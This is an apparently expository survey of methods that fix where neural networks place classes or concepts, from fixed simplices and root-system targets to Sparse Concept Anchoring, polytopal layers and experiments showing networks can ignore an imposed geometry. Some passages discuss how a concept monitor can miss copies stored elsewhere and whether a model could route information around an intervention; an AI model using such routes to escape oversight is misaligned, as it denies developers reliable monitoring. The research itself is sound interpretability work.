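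Classical linear discriminant analysis models each class as a cloud of points with a bell-shaped density around its mean, and gives all the clouds the same shape. It assigns each point to the class whose cloud most probably produced it. In the deep version, a neural network first maps each image to a point *z*, and the clouds describe those points. The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that give the training data the highest density.

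Maximizing the likelihood fails if all the parameters are free to change. In a test on artificial data with three classes, two of the clouds merged and training accuracy stuck at 67.1%, about what a model gets if it can't tell two of the three classes apart. The density at the centre of a cloud grows without limit as the cloud shrinks, so the network can raise the likelihood by squeezing each class onto its mean, and nothing in the likelihood stops two means from coinciding. Recomputing the means from each batch didn't help.

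Their remedy was to fix the means at the corners of a simplex, with every pair a distance of 6 apart. The clouds are round and share a single learned width σ. The network outputs exactly *d* = *K* − 1 numbers, the fewest that can hold the simplex. For an image of class *c* with mean μ_c and learned class frequency π_c, the loss is, up to a constant,

‖*z* − μ_c‖² / (2σ²) + (*d*/2) log σ² − log π_c

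With this change, the model reached 99.4% test accuracy on the artificial data. The likelihood is still unbounded, because σ can go to zero if every training image is mapped exactly to its class mean. The clusters are separate in that case, but the objective still favours removing all variation within a class.

This method gives each photograph a target position, so its distance from the origin is no longer arbitrary as it was in the tetrahedron example. The only number left to choose is σ, which sets the confidence for the whole network. With four equally frequent classes and σ = 1, a photograph exactly at its own corner gets a probability of 1/(1 + 3e^(−18)) for its class, which is practically one.

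The method's accuracy was close to that of ordinary classifiers. With a pretrained ResNet-50, it reached 96.35% on CIFAR-10 and 80.45% on CIFAR-100, against 96.30% and 80.85% for the ordinary classifier. On text, a pretrained language model that sorted user requests into 151 categories reached 88.1% with the method and 87.1% without it. Letting the clouds take any shared elliptical shape lowered accuracy, by more than five points on CIFAR-100.

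Bolatov and colleagues claim a "simple, interpretable latent geometry", but their evidence is a pair of plots that project CIFAR-10 representations onto the two directions of greatest variation. The new method's clusters are tight and separate, while the ordinary classifier's partly overlap. Ten equally distant cluster centers span nine dimensions. If they form an exact simplex and the clusters are round and the same size, the variation is equal in all nine dimensions, so a plot shows two-ninths of it, and small irregularities determine which two-ninths. Clusters that overlap in such a plot may also be well separated in the other dimensions, and the two methods' similar accuracy suggests that the ordinary classifier's clusters largely were.

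A better argument for the method's readability, which the group does not make, is that the last layer has only *K* − 1 numbers, so no directions are left outside the simplex. That layer would have no room for the toy network's fourth number, which recorded the outdoor scenes and never affected a score. Information about the setting could survive only as a small displacement around the corners, or in earlier layers.

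### Fixing only the lengths

The opposite approach fixes the lengths and leaves the arrangement to training. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that free lengths are the main reason ordinary training stops short of collapse. Training can shrink the classifier's weights and grow the representations to match, which lowers a penalty on the weights without changing the scores or improving the angles. The researchers therefore scale both the weights and the representations to length one and divide the scores by a fixed temperature τ. The scale *s* from the tetrahedron example is then 1/τ, the same for every photograph.

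NormFace, an older loss from face recognition, applies ordinary cross-entropy to these normalised vectors. For an image *i* with representation *u*_i, whose class has the weight vector *w*, it compares *w* · *u*_i with the scores of that image for the other classes. Koromilas and colleagues turned the comparison round. Their NTCE loss compares *w* · *u*_i with the scores that all the images in the batch get for the same class:

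−log [ exp(*w* · *u*_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(*w* · *u*_j/τ) ]

This gives many more comparisons when the batch is larger than the number of classes. But the sum over *j* includes other images of the same class, so for a cat image, the loss also pushes other cat images away from the cat vector. A variant called NONL sums only over images of other classes. The group proved that, for balanced classes in the unconstrained features model, all three losses have a simplex as their optimum, though no step in training sets any class's position.

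They compared the losses with ordinary cross-entropy and with the fixed simplex and dot-regression loss of Yang and colleagues. The transfer column in the table is a mean over eight other image tasks. For each task, they froze each trained network and fitted a new linear classifier to its representations. The last column is the effective rank of the within-class variation, roughly the number of directions over which it spreads.

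| Training method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer | Within-class rank, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| Fixed simplex, dot regression | 72.1 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 18.4 |
| NormFace | 72.4 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 13.6 |
| NTCE | 72.9 | 76.7 | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| NONL | 73.6 | 76.5 | 70.7 | 11.4 |

Effective rank doesn't measure the size of the variation. A spread of 0.01 and a spread of 50 have the same effective rank if they have the same shape, so a low value doesn't prove that the clusters are tight. The group's distance measurements are more direct, and on these too the normalised losses are closer to collapse than cross-entropy is. The group reports that the new losses matched the final geometry of cross-entropy on four of five measures in under 7.5% of the training steps that cross-entropy took.

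The transfer results come closest to a test of readability, because a linear classifier on frozen representations is a probe. On telling car models apart, the probe reached 25.9% with the cross-entropy network, 9.8% with the fixed simplex and 38.1% with NONL. Features that distinguish cars were thus much harder to decode from the fixed-simplex network. The simplex geometry itself can't be the cause, since NONL came closer to a simplex and transferred best. The cause may be the fixed weights, the dot-regression loss or the random assignment of classes to corners, because the comparison changed all three at once.

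The fixed simplex also helped less with unbalanced data than originally reported. When the smallest class was 1% the size of the largest, it scored 71.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.2% for cross-entropy, and 36.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 37.4%.

The paper's other proposal concerns supervised contrastive training, which pulls images with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. The network ends in an extra block, the projection head, which maps each representation to a vector of length one. After training, engineers usually discard this block and fit a linear classifier to the representations that fed into it. They call this classifier a linear probe, although here it is part of the finished system rather than a test of it.

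Koromilas and colleagues found that this last step breaks the alignment between the classifier and the representations. After probing, the mean squared distance between a representation and its class's weight vector was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.03 on CIFAR-100. For unit vectors, a squared distance of 1 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. They propose keeping the projection head, passing the training images through the network once, and using each class's average output as its weight vector, so that the weights match the class means by construction. The paper calls these weights fixed prototypes, although they are not set before training.

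Using fixed prototypes instead of linear probes hardly affected accuracy. Both scored 95.0% on CIFAR-10, 73.9% on CIFAR-100 and 75.1% on ImageNet, and the prototypes did two points better on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The choice matters more to someone inspecting the system. If she takes the class means as a guide to how it decides, she would be right about the version with prototypes but possibly wrong about the version with a probe, and accuracy alone would not be enough to tell.

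To justify the prototypes, the group proved that the contrastive loss has the same optima as a loss based on class means. They concluded that class means are the right classifier throughout training, but the theorem doesn't establish this for a network that hasn't reached an optimum. The CIFAR-100 network hadn't, since its class means had an effective rank of 66.7, compared with 99 for a simplex. Aligning the classifier with the class means by construction therefore doesn't guarantee that the means are evenly spaced.

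### More classes than a simplex can hold

A simplex in *n* dimensions has at most *n* + 1 vectors. A network whose last layer has 384 dimensions can therefore hold at most 385 classes this way, which is too few for ImageNet and far too few for face recognition. Gabdullin (2025), in *Using predefined vector systems as latent space configuration*, used larger sets of vectors and accepted smaller angles between them.

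The main set is the A_n root system, known from the study of symmetry. Its vectors have *n* + 1 coordinates, of which one is 1, one is −1 and the rest are 0. There are *n* + 1 places for the 1 and *n* remaining places for the −1, which makes *n*(*n* + 1) vectors, or 147,840 for *n* = 384. They lie in an *n*-dimensional subspace because each vector's coordinates add up to zero. For *n* = 2, the six vectors point to the corners of a regular hexagon and are spaced 60 degrees apart, whereas a simplex has three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart. Two vectors with their 1 in the same place and their −1 in different places have a dot product of 1 and squared lengths of 2, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1/2. Neighbours are therefore 60 degrees apart in any dimension, while every pair in a simplex of 385 vectors is just over 90 degrees apart.

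To fit the vectors into *n* numbers, Gabdullin dropped the last coordinate, which distorts the angles a little. For example, (1, 0, …, 0, −1) becomes (1, 0, …, 0), and its angle to (1, −1, 0, …, 0) changes from 60 to 45 degrees.

Training uses no classifier layer. For each batch, the program looks up the vectors assigned to the labels, computes the cosine between each representation and its assigned vector, and minimises one minus the average cosine. To classify an image, it picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine with the image's representation. Without a classifier layer, the size of the network doesn't depend on the number of classes, and a designer can reserve vectors for later classes. In a small two-dimensional experiment, an encoder learned five classes and then four more without a change to its architecture. The loss depends only on direction, so representations can have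 any length, as in the tetrahedron example.

Gabdullin assigns classes to vectors at random. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, training failed when he used the vectors in their original order and succeeded after he shuffled them. He attributes this to networks doing better with an uneven arrangement. A simpler explanation may be that neighbours in the original order tend to share a coordinate and so lie close together, while two vectors drawn at random from the full set are at right angles about 99% of the time. On the training images, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) reached 84.6% to 87.9% accuracy with shuffled vectors, against 89% for a version trained with cross-entropy.

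He tested very large numbers of classes by giving every ImageNet image its own label. With 147,000 classes, the transformer matched 92.8% of the images to their vectors. With 1.28 million classes and extra vectors interpolated between the original ones, a smaller encoder matched 87.1%. Each class in these runs had one image and a random vector, so the networks had memorised an arbitrary list, as Zhu and colleagues' networks did with random labels.

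A follow-up, *Exploring possible vector systems for faster training of neural networks* (Gabdullin, 2025), adds a second 1 to each vector. This gives about 28 million vectors in 384 dimensions, with cosines of up to 0.67 between them, and makes 14 dimensions enough for 1,000 classes. Training in 14 dimensions was faster than training with the A_n vectors in 384, but it took about 35 epochs to reach an accuracy that cross-entropy reached in 13.

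Packing the vectors more tightly makes individual directions harder to interpret. In a simplex of 1,000 classes, a representation exactly at the cat vector has a projection of −0.001 onto every other class direction. With the 14-dimensional vectors, its projection onto a neighbouring class can be 0.67. Someone who looked only at that neighbour's direction would see a strong signal for a class the network has not chosen, so they have to compare all the directions before interpreting any one of them.

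### Fixing the weights of inner layers

Liu (2024), in *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, extended the fixed simplex to layers before the last. The method builds on the finding that, beyond a certain depth, every layer of a trained network already separates the classes by the nearest-mean rule. Liu replaced the weight matrices of those layers with simplex ETFs and trained the rest with the usual cross-entropy loss. An adaptive version trains a layer until the nearest-mean rule misclassifies fewer than 10% of images at that layer, then fixes the layer's weights.

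The tests used one dataset, Fashion-MNIST. A five-layer network had a test accuracy of 89.6% with no layers fixed, 89.4% with the last layer fixed, 89.2% with the last two fixed, and 88.5% with the last three fixed. In a vision transformer with three blocks, fixing every fully connected layer outside the attention mechanism cut the number of learned parameters from 9.5 million to 3.2 million and left accuracy at 89.8%. Liu did not measure interpretability, but mentions that neural collapse might improve it and that it could get worse when a layer stops separating the classes.

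The method fixes weights rather than the positions of the representations. Each inner layer of the five-layer network has 128 inputs and 128 outputs. In the orientation Liu gives for the simplex, the weight matrix of such a layer subtracts the mean of the 128 activations from each activation and multiplies the result by 1.004. The matrix leaves its input almost unchanged and is unrelated to the ten classes. The fact that accuracy did not fall much is therefore evidence that the later layers had little left to do, but only weak evidence that a simplex is a good arrangement for them.

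Imposing order on a network's last layers can leave the features just before them less tidily clustered than in an ordinary network. When the last two or three layers were fixed, the nearest-mean rule at first classified the output of the last trainable layer well. Partway through training, its accuracy there dropped sharply, although the network's own accuracy barely fell and the classes stayed well separated in earlier layers.

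## What becomes easier to read when locations are fixed

The argument that fixed locations make a network easier to inspect is that the designer knows where a concept lies because she chose its location. Training sends inputs that have the concept to that location and keeps other inputs away from it. She can therefore monitor, edit or remove the concept without searching for it.

The designer knows the chosen place without running an experiment, but only an experiment can show whether training sends the right inputs there. How much training has to get right depends on whether she wants to monitor the concept or remove it. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a representation comes close to the chosen place will miss any inputs with the concept that end up elsewhere, and it will raise false alarms for any inputs without the concept that come close. Removal is more demanding because nothing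 else may depend on the part of the network that she deletes, and the network must not hold a second copy of the concept elsewhere. The argument's conclusion about removal depends on the unstated assumption that there is no second copy.

### How Sparse Concept Anchoring places a concept

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the argument on the colour autoencoder from the first section. It receives a colour as three numbers between 0 and 1 (the amounts of red, green and blue), compresses it into a representation *z* of four or five numbers, and reconstructs the colour from *z*. The network scales every *z* to length one, so all representations lie on the surface of a sphere, and the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them.

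Sparse Concept Anchoring adds several penalties to the reconstruction error. In the table, *v* is the direction reserved for red, (1, 0, 0, 0), and *u* is a direction the designer wants to keep empty.

| Term | Penalty | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of (*z*_i · *z*_j)^100 over pairs in a batch | all colours |
| Anchor | 1 − *z* · *v* | colours labelled "red" |
| Subspace | sum of the squared coordinates outside the chosen dimensions | colours labelled "vibrant" |
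| Repulsion from a direction | max(0, *z* · *u*) | all colours |
| Repulsion from a dimension | the square of that coordinate | all colours |

The separation term has an exponent of 100, so it pushes apart only near-duplicates. Two representations with a cosine of 0.99 incur a penalty of about 0.37, while two with a cosine of 0.9 incur about 0.00003. The anchor term is zero when a labelled red lies exactly on *v*. The subspace term is for concepts that need more than one direction. Fraser and Wielopolski used it in some runs to confine bright, saturated colours to the first two dimensions, where the hues formed a colour wheel. The repulsion terms need no labels because they apply to all representations.

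Only the anchor term uses the label "red", and on average 83 of the 96,064 training examples carried it, or about 0.09%. Pure red had an 8% chance of receiving the label each time it came up in training. By the same formula, an orange at (1, 0.5, 0) had about a 0.8% chance, and blue, cyan and white never received it.

The supervision was heavier than that percentage suggests. The training colours formed a grid of only 512, so each appeared about 188 times in the 96,064 examples, and pure red was labelled about 15 times. The label noise was also mild, since it consisted mainly of missing labels, whereas a person labelling text for malice would sometimes mark the wrong passage.

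Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 autoencoders from different random starting points for each experiment, and in the two main experiments every run produced the intended arrangement. This is good evidence that a few labels can bring a concept to a chosen location. But the grid covered the whole range of colours, so the experiment does not test whether an unfamiliar kind of red would go there too.

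To get this result, Fraser and Wielopolski had to tune the penalty weights by hand. They found no fixed set that worked well, so they varied the weights during training and adjusted the schedule while watching the representations move. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later post summarising the work, lists ten settings of time and weight for the anchor and repulsion terms in one of the two main designs. Fixing the location of red saves the designer from searching for it in the trained network, but she has to find a schedule that puts it there.

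### Suppressing red

With red in a known direction, an engineer can suppress it while the network runs by subtracting each representation's component along *v*, the same operation as in the removal test of the first section. A pure red that lies exactly on *v* becomes the zero vector. The decoder, the half of the network that reconstructs the colour, then has nothing to go on except its own constants. If those constants produce a middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error for pure red, (1, 0, 0), is

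(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/3 = 1/4

In Fraser and Wielopolski's autoencoder, suppression raised the error for red from 0.000 to 0.284, and red came out as a dark grey. The error stayed at 0.000 for lime and purple, whose representations are at right angles to red's.

Colours between these extremes degraded more the closer they were to red. The subtraction moves a representation by *z* · *v*, so the squared error should grow with the square of *z* · *v*, and a colour with a cosine of 0.5 to red should have about a quarter of red's error. Fraser and Wielopolski built a measure of each colour's similarity to pure red and compared its square with the error after suppression. In the reported model, the fit had an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. This indirectly supports the monitoring part of the argument, because it suggests that the first coordinate measures how red a colour is, even for colours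 that were never labelled.

### Deleting red

Suppression leaves the weights intact, so anyone who has the model can undo it. To remove red permanently, Fraser and Wielopolski set the weights that write or read the first coordinate to zero. The network still scales the remaining coordinates to length one.

In the model trained with attraction only, this deletion damaged cyan as much as red. The table shows the increase in error for each intervention.

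| Colour | Attraction only: suppression | Attraction only: deletion | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cyan is the opposite of red on a colour wheel, and the network had placed it near (−1, 0, 0, 0). That is as far from the red anchor as a representation can be, so a monitor for red would never mistake cyan for red. But cyan depended on the same coordinate as red, so deleting that coordinate removed both colours. For a deletion to leave other inputs intact, they must not depend on the deleted coordinate, however far they are from the anchor.

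Suppression spared cyan because the version in the paper's appendix subtracts the component along *v* only from representations where that component is positive. Subtracting it from every representation would also erase a cyan at the opposite pole. Zeroing a weight cannot be restricted to positive components in this way.

Deletion still raised cyan's error by 0.25 in a further experiment with the red anchor and no subspace term, so the damage to cyan was not a side effect of arranging the hues in a wheel.

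To make deletion selective, Fraser and Wielopolski added both kinds of repulsion. One pushed every colour off the first dimension, and the other pushed every colour away from the pole opposite red. Repulsion dominated early in training and cleared the dimension, then the anchor term pulled red into the empty space. Deleting the dimension now raised red's error by 0.34 and left the other listed colours unharmed. This model also had five dimensions instead of four and two hidden layers on each side instead of one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repulsion. Repulsion is still the most likely explanation, because it emptied the half of the axis where cyan had been.

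The method also worked for hue, a concept that needs two dimensions. When only the subspace term was active, deleting the first two dimensions removed hue but preserved brightness. The error rose by between 0.16 and 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, and stayed at 0.00 for black, grey and white.

### What the error figures can prove

Fraser and Wielopolski compare the error after deletion with a theoretical value of 1/3. Deleting the main coordinate of a pure red representation leaves almost nothing, and scaling the remainder back to length one sends it in some other direction. If the reconstructed colour is effectively random, with each of its three numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, then each number has an expected squared error of 1/3, so the expected mean squared error is also 1/3.

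The paper calls 1/4 and 1/3 theoretical bounds, but they are expected errors under assumptions about the decoder's output, and the results slightly exceed both. The largest possible error for red is 1, which would occur if the network reconstructed it as cyan. Outputting pure black would also give an error of exactly 1/3. A random colour gives an error of 1/3 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so an error of 0.34 in one model is only weak support for the random-directions explanation. The errors do show that the decoder can no longer reproduce red.

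*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* goes further and claims that the geometry puts an analytical bound on the side effects of deletion. The two calculations concern red itself, so they don't bound the effects on other colours. The geometry does, however, determine how far deletion moves a representation. If the first coordinate is *x*, deleting it and rescaling the rest rotates the representation by arcsin |*x*|, so a colour with *x* = 0.1 moves by less than six degrees. How much that changes the output depends on the decoder, so someone would still have to measure the effect.

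The figures in the table also come from selected models. For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski kept the runs that no other run beat on all three criteria: reconstruction error, closeness to the intended arrangement, and selectivity. They then reported the run with the highest selectivity. Selectivity is the R² between the damage to each colour and a power of its similarity to red (the square for suppression, the cube for deletion).

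| Intervention | Selectivity over 60 runs | Reported model |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, attraction only | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Deletion, with repulsion | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.98 |

Suppression therefore worked about equally well in every run, while the success of deletion depended on the random starting point. Someone training a large model can't train it sixty times and keep the best one, so the average and spread across runs are more relevant than the results of the reported model.

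Deletion may also leave a trace, because inputs that used to activate the missing dimension could have unusually small activations before the rescaling step. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that examining those activations might reveal what the developer had removed, but they leave open whether an attacker could use this to recover it.

### Copies outside the reserved place

The autoencoder could hardly encode red anywhere other than at its anchor. The decoder receives only four or five numbers, and if a representation of length one lies exactly on the anchor, all its other coordinates are zero, so they cannot hold a second copy.

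That is convenient for removal, but it would be a serious drawback in a larger network, because a representation exactly on the anchor contains nothing except "red". A language model's representation of a word in a malicious passage must also encode the word's meaning, its grammatical role and other information, so training could pull it only part of the way towards an anchor for malice. The remaining coordinates could then hold another copy of the information about malice, which the anchor term would not penalise.

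In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, information can also bypass the reserved place. Residual connections carry a representation past a layer unchanged, and attention brings in information from other positions in the text. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* names transformers as the most pressing next step and leaves open whether a model could use these routes to avoid an intervention.

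Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives a reason to expect trouble, using the example of a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate-speak. A developer who wants the model to learn only the arithmetic might remove the pirate-speak direction from each training update. According to Goodfire, this fails because talking like a pirate still helps the model fit the data, so the model learns to represent it another way.

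This objection applies less to anchoring than it first seems to, because an anchor does not discourage the network from representing red and only lowers the training loss for doing so in one place rather than others. The post on anchoring makes the same argument in response to critics who fear that the method would teach models to hide concepts. Goodfire's point would have more force if a developer deleted the reserved dimension and then continued training on data that require the concept, because training would then strongly favor rebuilding the concept outside any reserved dimension.

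Engineers can also find a removable concept direction after training. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) extracted concept directions from 29 ordinary language models and projected each one out. This reduced the separation between inputs with and without the concept by a median of 2,552 times as much as removing a random direction did. The paper warns against taking this ratio at face value. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of only 1/*d* with any given direction, so doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio, whatever the quality of the concept direction. The comparison also excludes cases in which removing the concept direction failed to reduce the separation. Still, projection worked without fixing these directions before training. Anchoring removes the need to search for the direction and, with repulsion, can clear a dimension of everything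 else.

It is unclear how well these advantages would carry over to larger networks, since the autoencoder is tiny. Its four-dimensional version has 263 learned numbers, based on a count of its connections. According to the post, about 96,000 training examples is a lot for such a simple model, though the relative overhead should be smaller in larger ones. The post also leaves open how many concepts a designer could anchor before the penalties began to interfere with each other or with the task.

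### Class anchors and concept anchors

In a classifier with a fixed prototype for each class, a representation's location adds nothing to the class scores if the network outputs them all. In the toy network with four fixed weight vectors, the score for cat is *w*(cat) · *h*, and projecting a photograph's representation onto the cat direction gives the same number, up to scale. The four scores together also determine where the representation lies within the three-dimensional space of the tetrahedron, so its distance from each corner adds no information. If the network outputs only the winning class, the location does add information, because it shows how close the other classes came.

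A class anchor still has some practical value because the designer can give "cat" the same direction in two networks and compare the networks. But a class anchor in the last layer is redundant as a way to learn what a network has detected in a photograph.

The objection is much weaker against a concept anchor, which reserves a place for a property that the network does not have to output. Suppose the designer of the toy network reserves the fourth number for "is outdoors" and training puts the information there. The four class scores don't indicate whether an image is outdoors, so she learns something new about what the network has encoded by reading the fourth number. This doesn't show whether that information affects the scores, and the next section examines tests for that. Concept anchors also constrain the network far less, since a class-anchored network assigns a target to every training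 image.

The colour experiment demonstrates only part of this advantage. It shows that a reserved location supports editing, but not that it helps with monitoring, because red is visible in the autoencoder's input and output without inspecting the middle layer. A good test of monitoring would anchor a property that the output does not show, then count how often the monitor missed it or raised a false alarm.

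Both kinds of anchor depend on their labels. If the photographs labelled "outdoors" mostly contain blue sky, the reserved direction may end up representing blue sky, just as the ship corner may collect pictures of water. With colours, this risk is small because the reconstruction task rewards placing similar colours close together, and there is little doubt about which colours resemble red. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that in language, similarity depends on context and labels are more subjective. An anchor for malice would have to draw in kinds of malice that nobody had labelled, and their results can't show whether it would.

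### Fixing the form and leaving the concepts open

Sparse Concept Anchoring works only for concepts that someone has listed. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It prescribes the form of a representation, and training determines what its parts stand for.

A polytope is a flat-sided shape with corners, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. After certain layers, the network replaces each representation with the nearest point in a polytope, and the next layer receives only that point. Every point in a polytope is a mixture of its corners, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Suppose the corners are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A representation at (1, 1) is already inside, and its weights on the three corners, in order, are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A representation at (4, 4) is outside, so the network moves it to (2,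 2), where the weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

The group calls the corners archetypes. Each archetype is a weighted average of encoded training data, and the network learns which data to include by training on its ordinary task, without concept labels. The mixture weights are unique if the archetypes are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are no more archetypes than dimensions. The designer chooses the number of archetypes and which layers get a polytope. The group chose both fully connected hidden layers in its small image classifiers, the narrow middle layer in its autoencoders, and the last set of image features in its largest models.

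The constraint reduces accuracy, but by less as the number of archetypes grows. With polytopes at two layers, a small classifier on CIFAR-10 scored 75.7% with three archetypes and 82.2% with 25, compared with 82.3% for the unconstrained network. On ImageNet, a larger network scored 78.6% with 128 archetypes, compared with 81.2% without the constraint. A smaller set of archetypes is easier to inspect, so the designer has to choose between higher accuracy and a shorter explanation.

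An explanation in this system is a list of mixture weights. When a linear classifier follows the polytope, as in the ImageNet models, the score for a class is exactly the sum of each archetype's weight times its own score for that class, apart from a constant. If two archetypes score 6 and −1 for "snake" and an image is 70% the first and 30% the second, the image's score is 4.2 − 0.3 = 3.9. The classifier receives nothing else about the image, so the network uses these weights in the sense of the first section.

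The weights help a person understand an image only if the archetypes mean something to her, and the evidence that they do is a set of pictures. Wedenborg and colleagues trained an autoencoder with three archetypes on Fashion-MNIST and displayed the four training images with the largest weight on each. The three groups show upper-body clothes, lower-body clothes, and footwear. For a photograph of a snake, they illustrate one archetype with pictures of a small snake in a landscape and the other with close views of a hognose snake's scales. These readings are plausible, but a person can often find a theme in four pictures, and a few images at the extremes don't show what a weight of 0.3 means for an ordinary image.

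Archetypes and anchors therefore have roughly opposite strengths. With an anchor, the designer knows beforehand what the direction is for, but the network may store relevant information elsewhere. With a polytope, she knows that the weights contain everything the next layer receives, but the archetypes are not located in the sense used here, because she has to name them after training, as she would name the directions from a sparse autoencoder.

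When further non-linear layers follow the polytope, the simple sum no longer holds, and Wedenborg and colleagues say that someone must test how the weights affect the output. They removed the archetype with the largest weight, rescaled the others to sum to one, and compared the result with removing a random archetype. In the small classifiers, removing the largest changed more predictions. This confirms that the later layers respond to the mixture, but almost any set of archetypes would pass the test, because removing the largest usually moves the representation much further, whether or not any of the archetypes corresponds to something a person could name. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, removing the largest leaves 0, 0.67 and 0.33, while removing the smallest leaves 0.78, 0.22 and 0.

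## Whether the network uses the geometry it was given

Training can put a feature where the designer wants it without making the rest of the network use it there. Suppose the toy network must also report whether a photograph shows an outdoor scene. The designer reserves the fourth number for this, and training sets it to +1 for outdoor scenes and −1 for indoor ones. But the earlier layers also write the same information into a fifth number, and the network's answer depends only on the fifth. A plot of the fourth number shows two clean groups, and a probe on it is always right, but changing the fourth number doesn't change the answer. A geometry like this is decorative, because the reserved part of the representation has the intended shape but the later layers get the information from somewhere else.

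Measuring the representations alone cannot show that a network uses the geometry it was given. Su and Zhang (2026) prove in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* that a feature can be perfectly decodable even though the network doesn't use it, like the fourth number in the first section's toy network. A different classifier could receive identical representations and use that feature. Clusters can therefore be tight, angles correct and probes accurate even when the network doesn't use the geometry.

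The weight matrix *W* of a final linear layer determines which part of a representation *h* has no effect on the output. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, split *h* into a part that lies in the span of the weight vectors in *W* and a part at right angles to all of them, which contributes zero to every score. In their image classifier, *h* has 192 numbers and there are 100 classes, so the second part has at least 92 dimensions. They also found that information about a task can build up in the part that the finished network's last layer does not use, although the amounts were small. In a network that estimates which way surfaces face, a single random direction in this part explained on average 1.7% of the variation in the final model's errors before training and 5.2% afterwards. The image classifier showed no such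 rise.

Class prototypes in the last layer are mostly safe from this problem if they are also the classifier's weights, as in the fixed simplex of Yang and colleagues. A feature in a middle layer is at greater risk because the later layers can learn to use any channel (one of the numbers in the representation).

### A sphere and a helix in three channels

BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, set a puzzle in 2026 about a small text classifier. A pretrained encoder turns each text into a vector, and a five-layer network uses the vector to give eight yes-or-no answers, including whether the text mentions a country. One entrant trained a new version of the network in which the "country" feature had to follow a shape chosen in advance. The entrant reserved three of the 64 channels in a middle layer for this shape and left the other 61 free.

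The first shape was a pair of concentric spherical shells. Texts with a country belonged near the inner shell and the others near the outer one, and both groups spread out in all directions. The second shape was a tube around a helix, where the groups differed in their distance from the helix instead of from a centre. Because the label depends on a distance in both cases, no flat boundary in the three channels separates the groups.

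The entrant built the sphere in stages. At first, a fixed formula only kept the three-channel code within a maximum radius. Next, the program drew target points from the whole shape in every training batch, matched them to the codes so as to minimise the total distance, and pulled each code towards its match. This spread the codes out but did not use the labels. In the third stage, the program matched each group separately, pulling the codes for texts with a country towards the inner shell and the rest towards the outer one. Two further loss terms pushed each code towards the right radius.

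Two measurements tracked the result. The geometry probe uses only the code and checks whether its distance from the centre is closer to the inner or the outer radius. The probe has no weights to train, so it can succeed only if the feature is in the intended form. The causal measure replaces each text's code with points from the inner shell, then with points from the outer shell, while keeping the other 61 channels fixed. It records the average difference this makes to the "country" logit, the score that the network converts into a probability.

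The table gives the results for the sphere. The probe columns show the AUC, which is the probability that a random text with a country scores higher than a random text without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training stage | Geometry probe | Effect of replacing the code | Probe on the other 61 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code confined to the allowed region | 0.2021 | 0.0187 | 0.9996 |
| Codes spread over the whole shape | 0.5585 | 0.0206 | 0.9981 |
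| Each group matched to its own shell | 0.9998 | 0.0188 | 0.9998 |

The geometry went from wrong to almost perfect, but the code's effect on the answer did not change. A change of 0.0188 in the logit moves a probability of 50% to about 50.5%. The result was the same for the helix, with a geometry probe score of 0.9996 and an effect of 0.0389.

The network nevertheless distinguished texts with a country from those without one almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9996 in the third stage on the sphere. The later layers compute everything from the 64 channels, and the three reserved ones had almost no influence, so the answer must have come from the other 61. These were also easier to read, since a linear probe on the whole layer did nearly as well as possible, whereas finding a distance from a centre takes a non-linear step. The loss terms for the shape acted only on the code, and nothing in training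 rewarded the later layers for using it.

In a later version, the entrant also trained the output to respond to the code. This raised the effect on the sphere to about 3.1, enough to move a probability from 18% to 82%.

This result covers one feature in one small network, so it can't show how often an imposed geometry goes unused. It does show that a designer can specify a shape, confirm with a strict probe that the feature has it, and still end up with a network that doesn't use it. Fraser and Wielopolski's deletions of red succeeded in an autoencoder with four or five channels in its middle layer, which left almost no room for a second copy of the feature. The network here has 61 free channels, so it has plenty of room for one.

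### The same gap without an imposed geometry

Ordinary networks also hold information that they don't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. It has a representation for each patch of the image and an extra one, called CLS, from which it computes its answer. In the final layers, a linear probe on a patch that contained a shape recovered the total count more than 90% of the time. Replacing that patch's representation with one from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. This is partly a result of the design, since no information can pass from a patch to CLS after the last layer.

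In the middle layers, by contrast, linear probes on the same patches did poorly, but copying one of those patches from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The middle layers may hold the count in a form that linear probes can't detect. So a designer can't conclude from a poor linear probe result at the reserved place that the network isn't using it.

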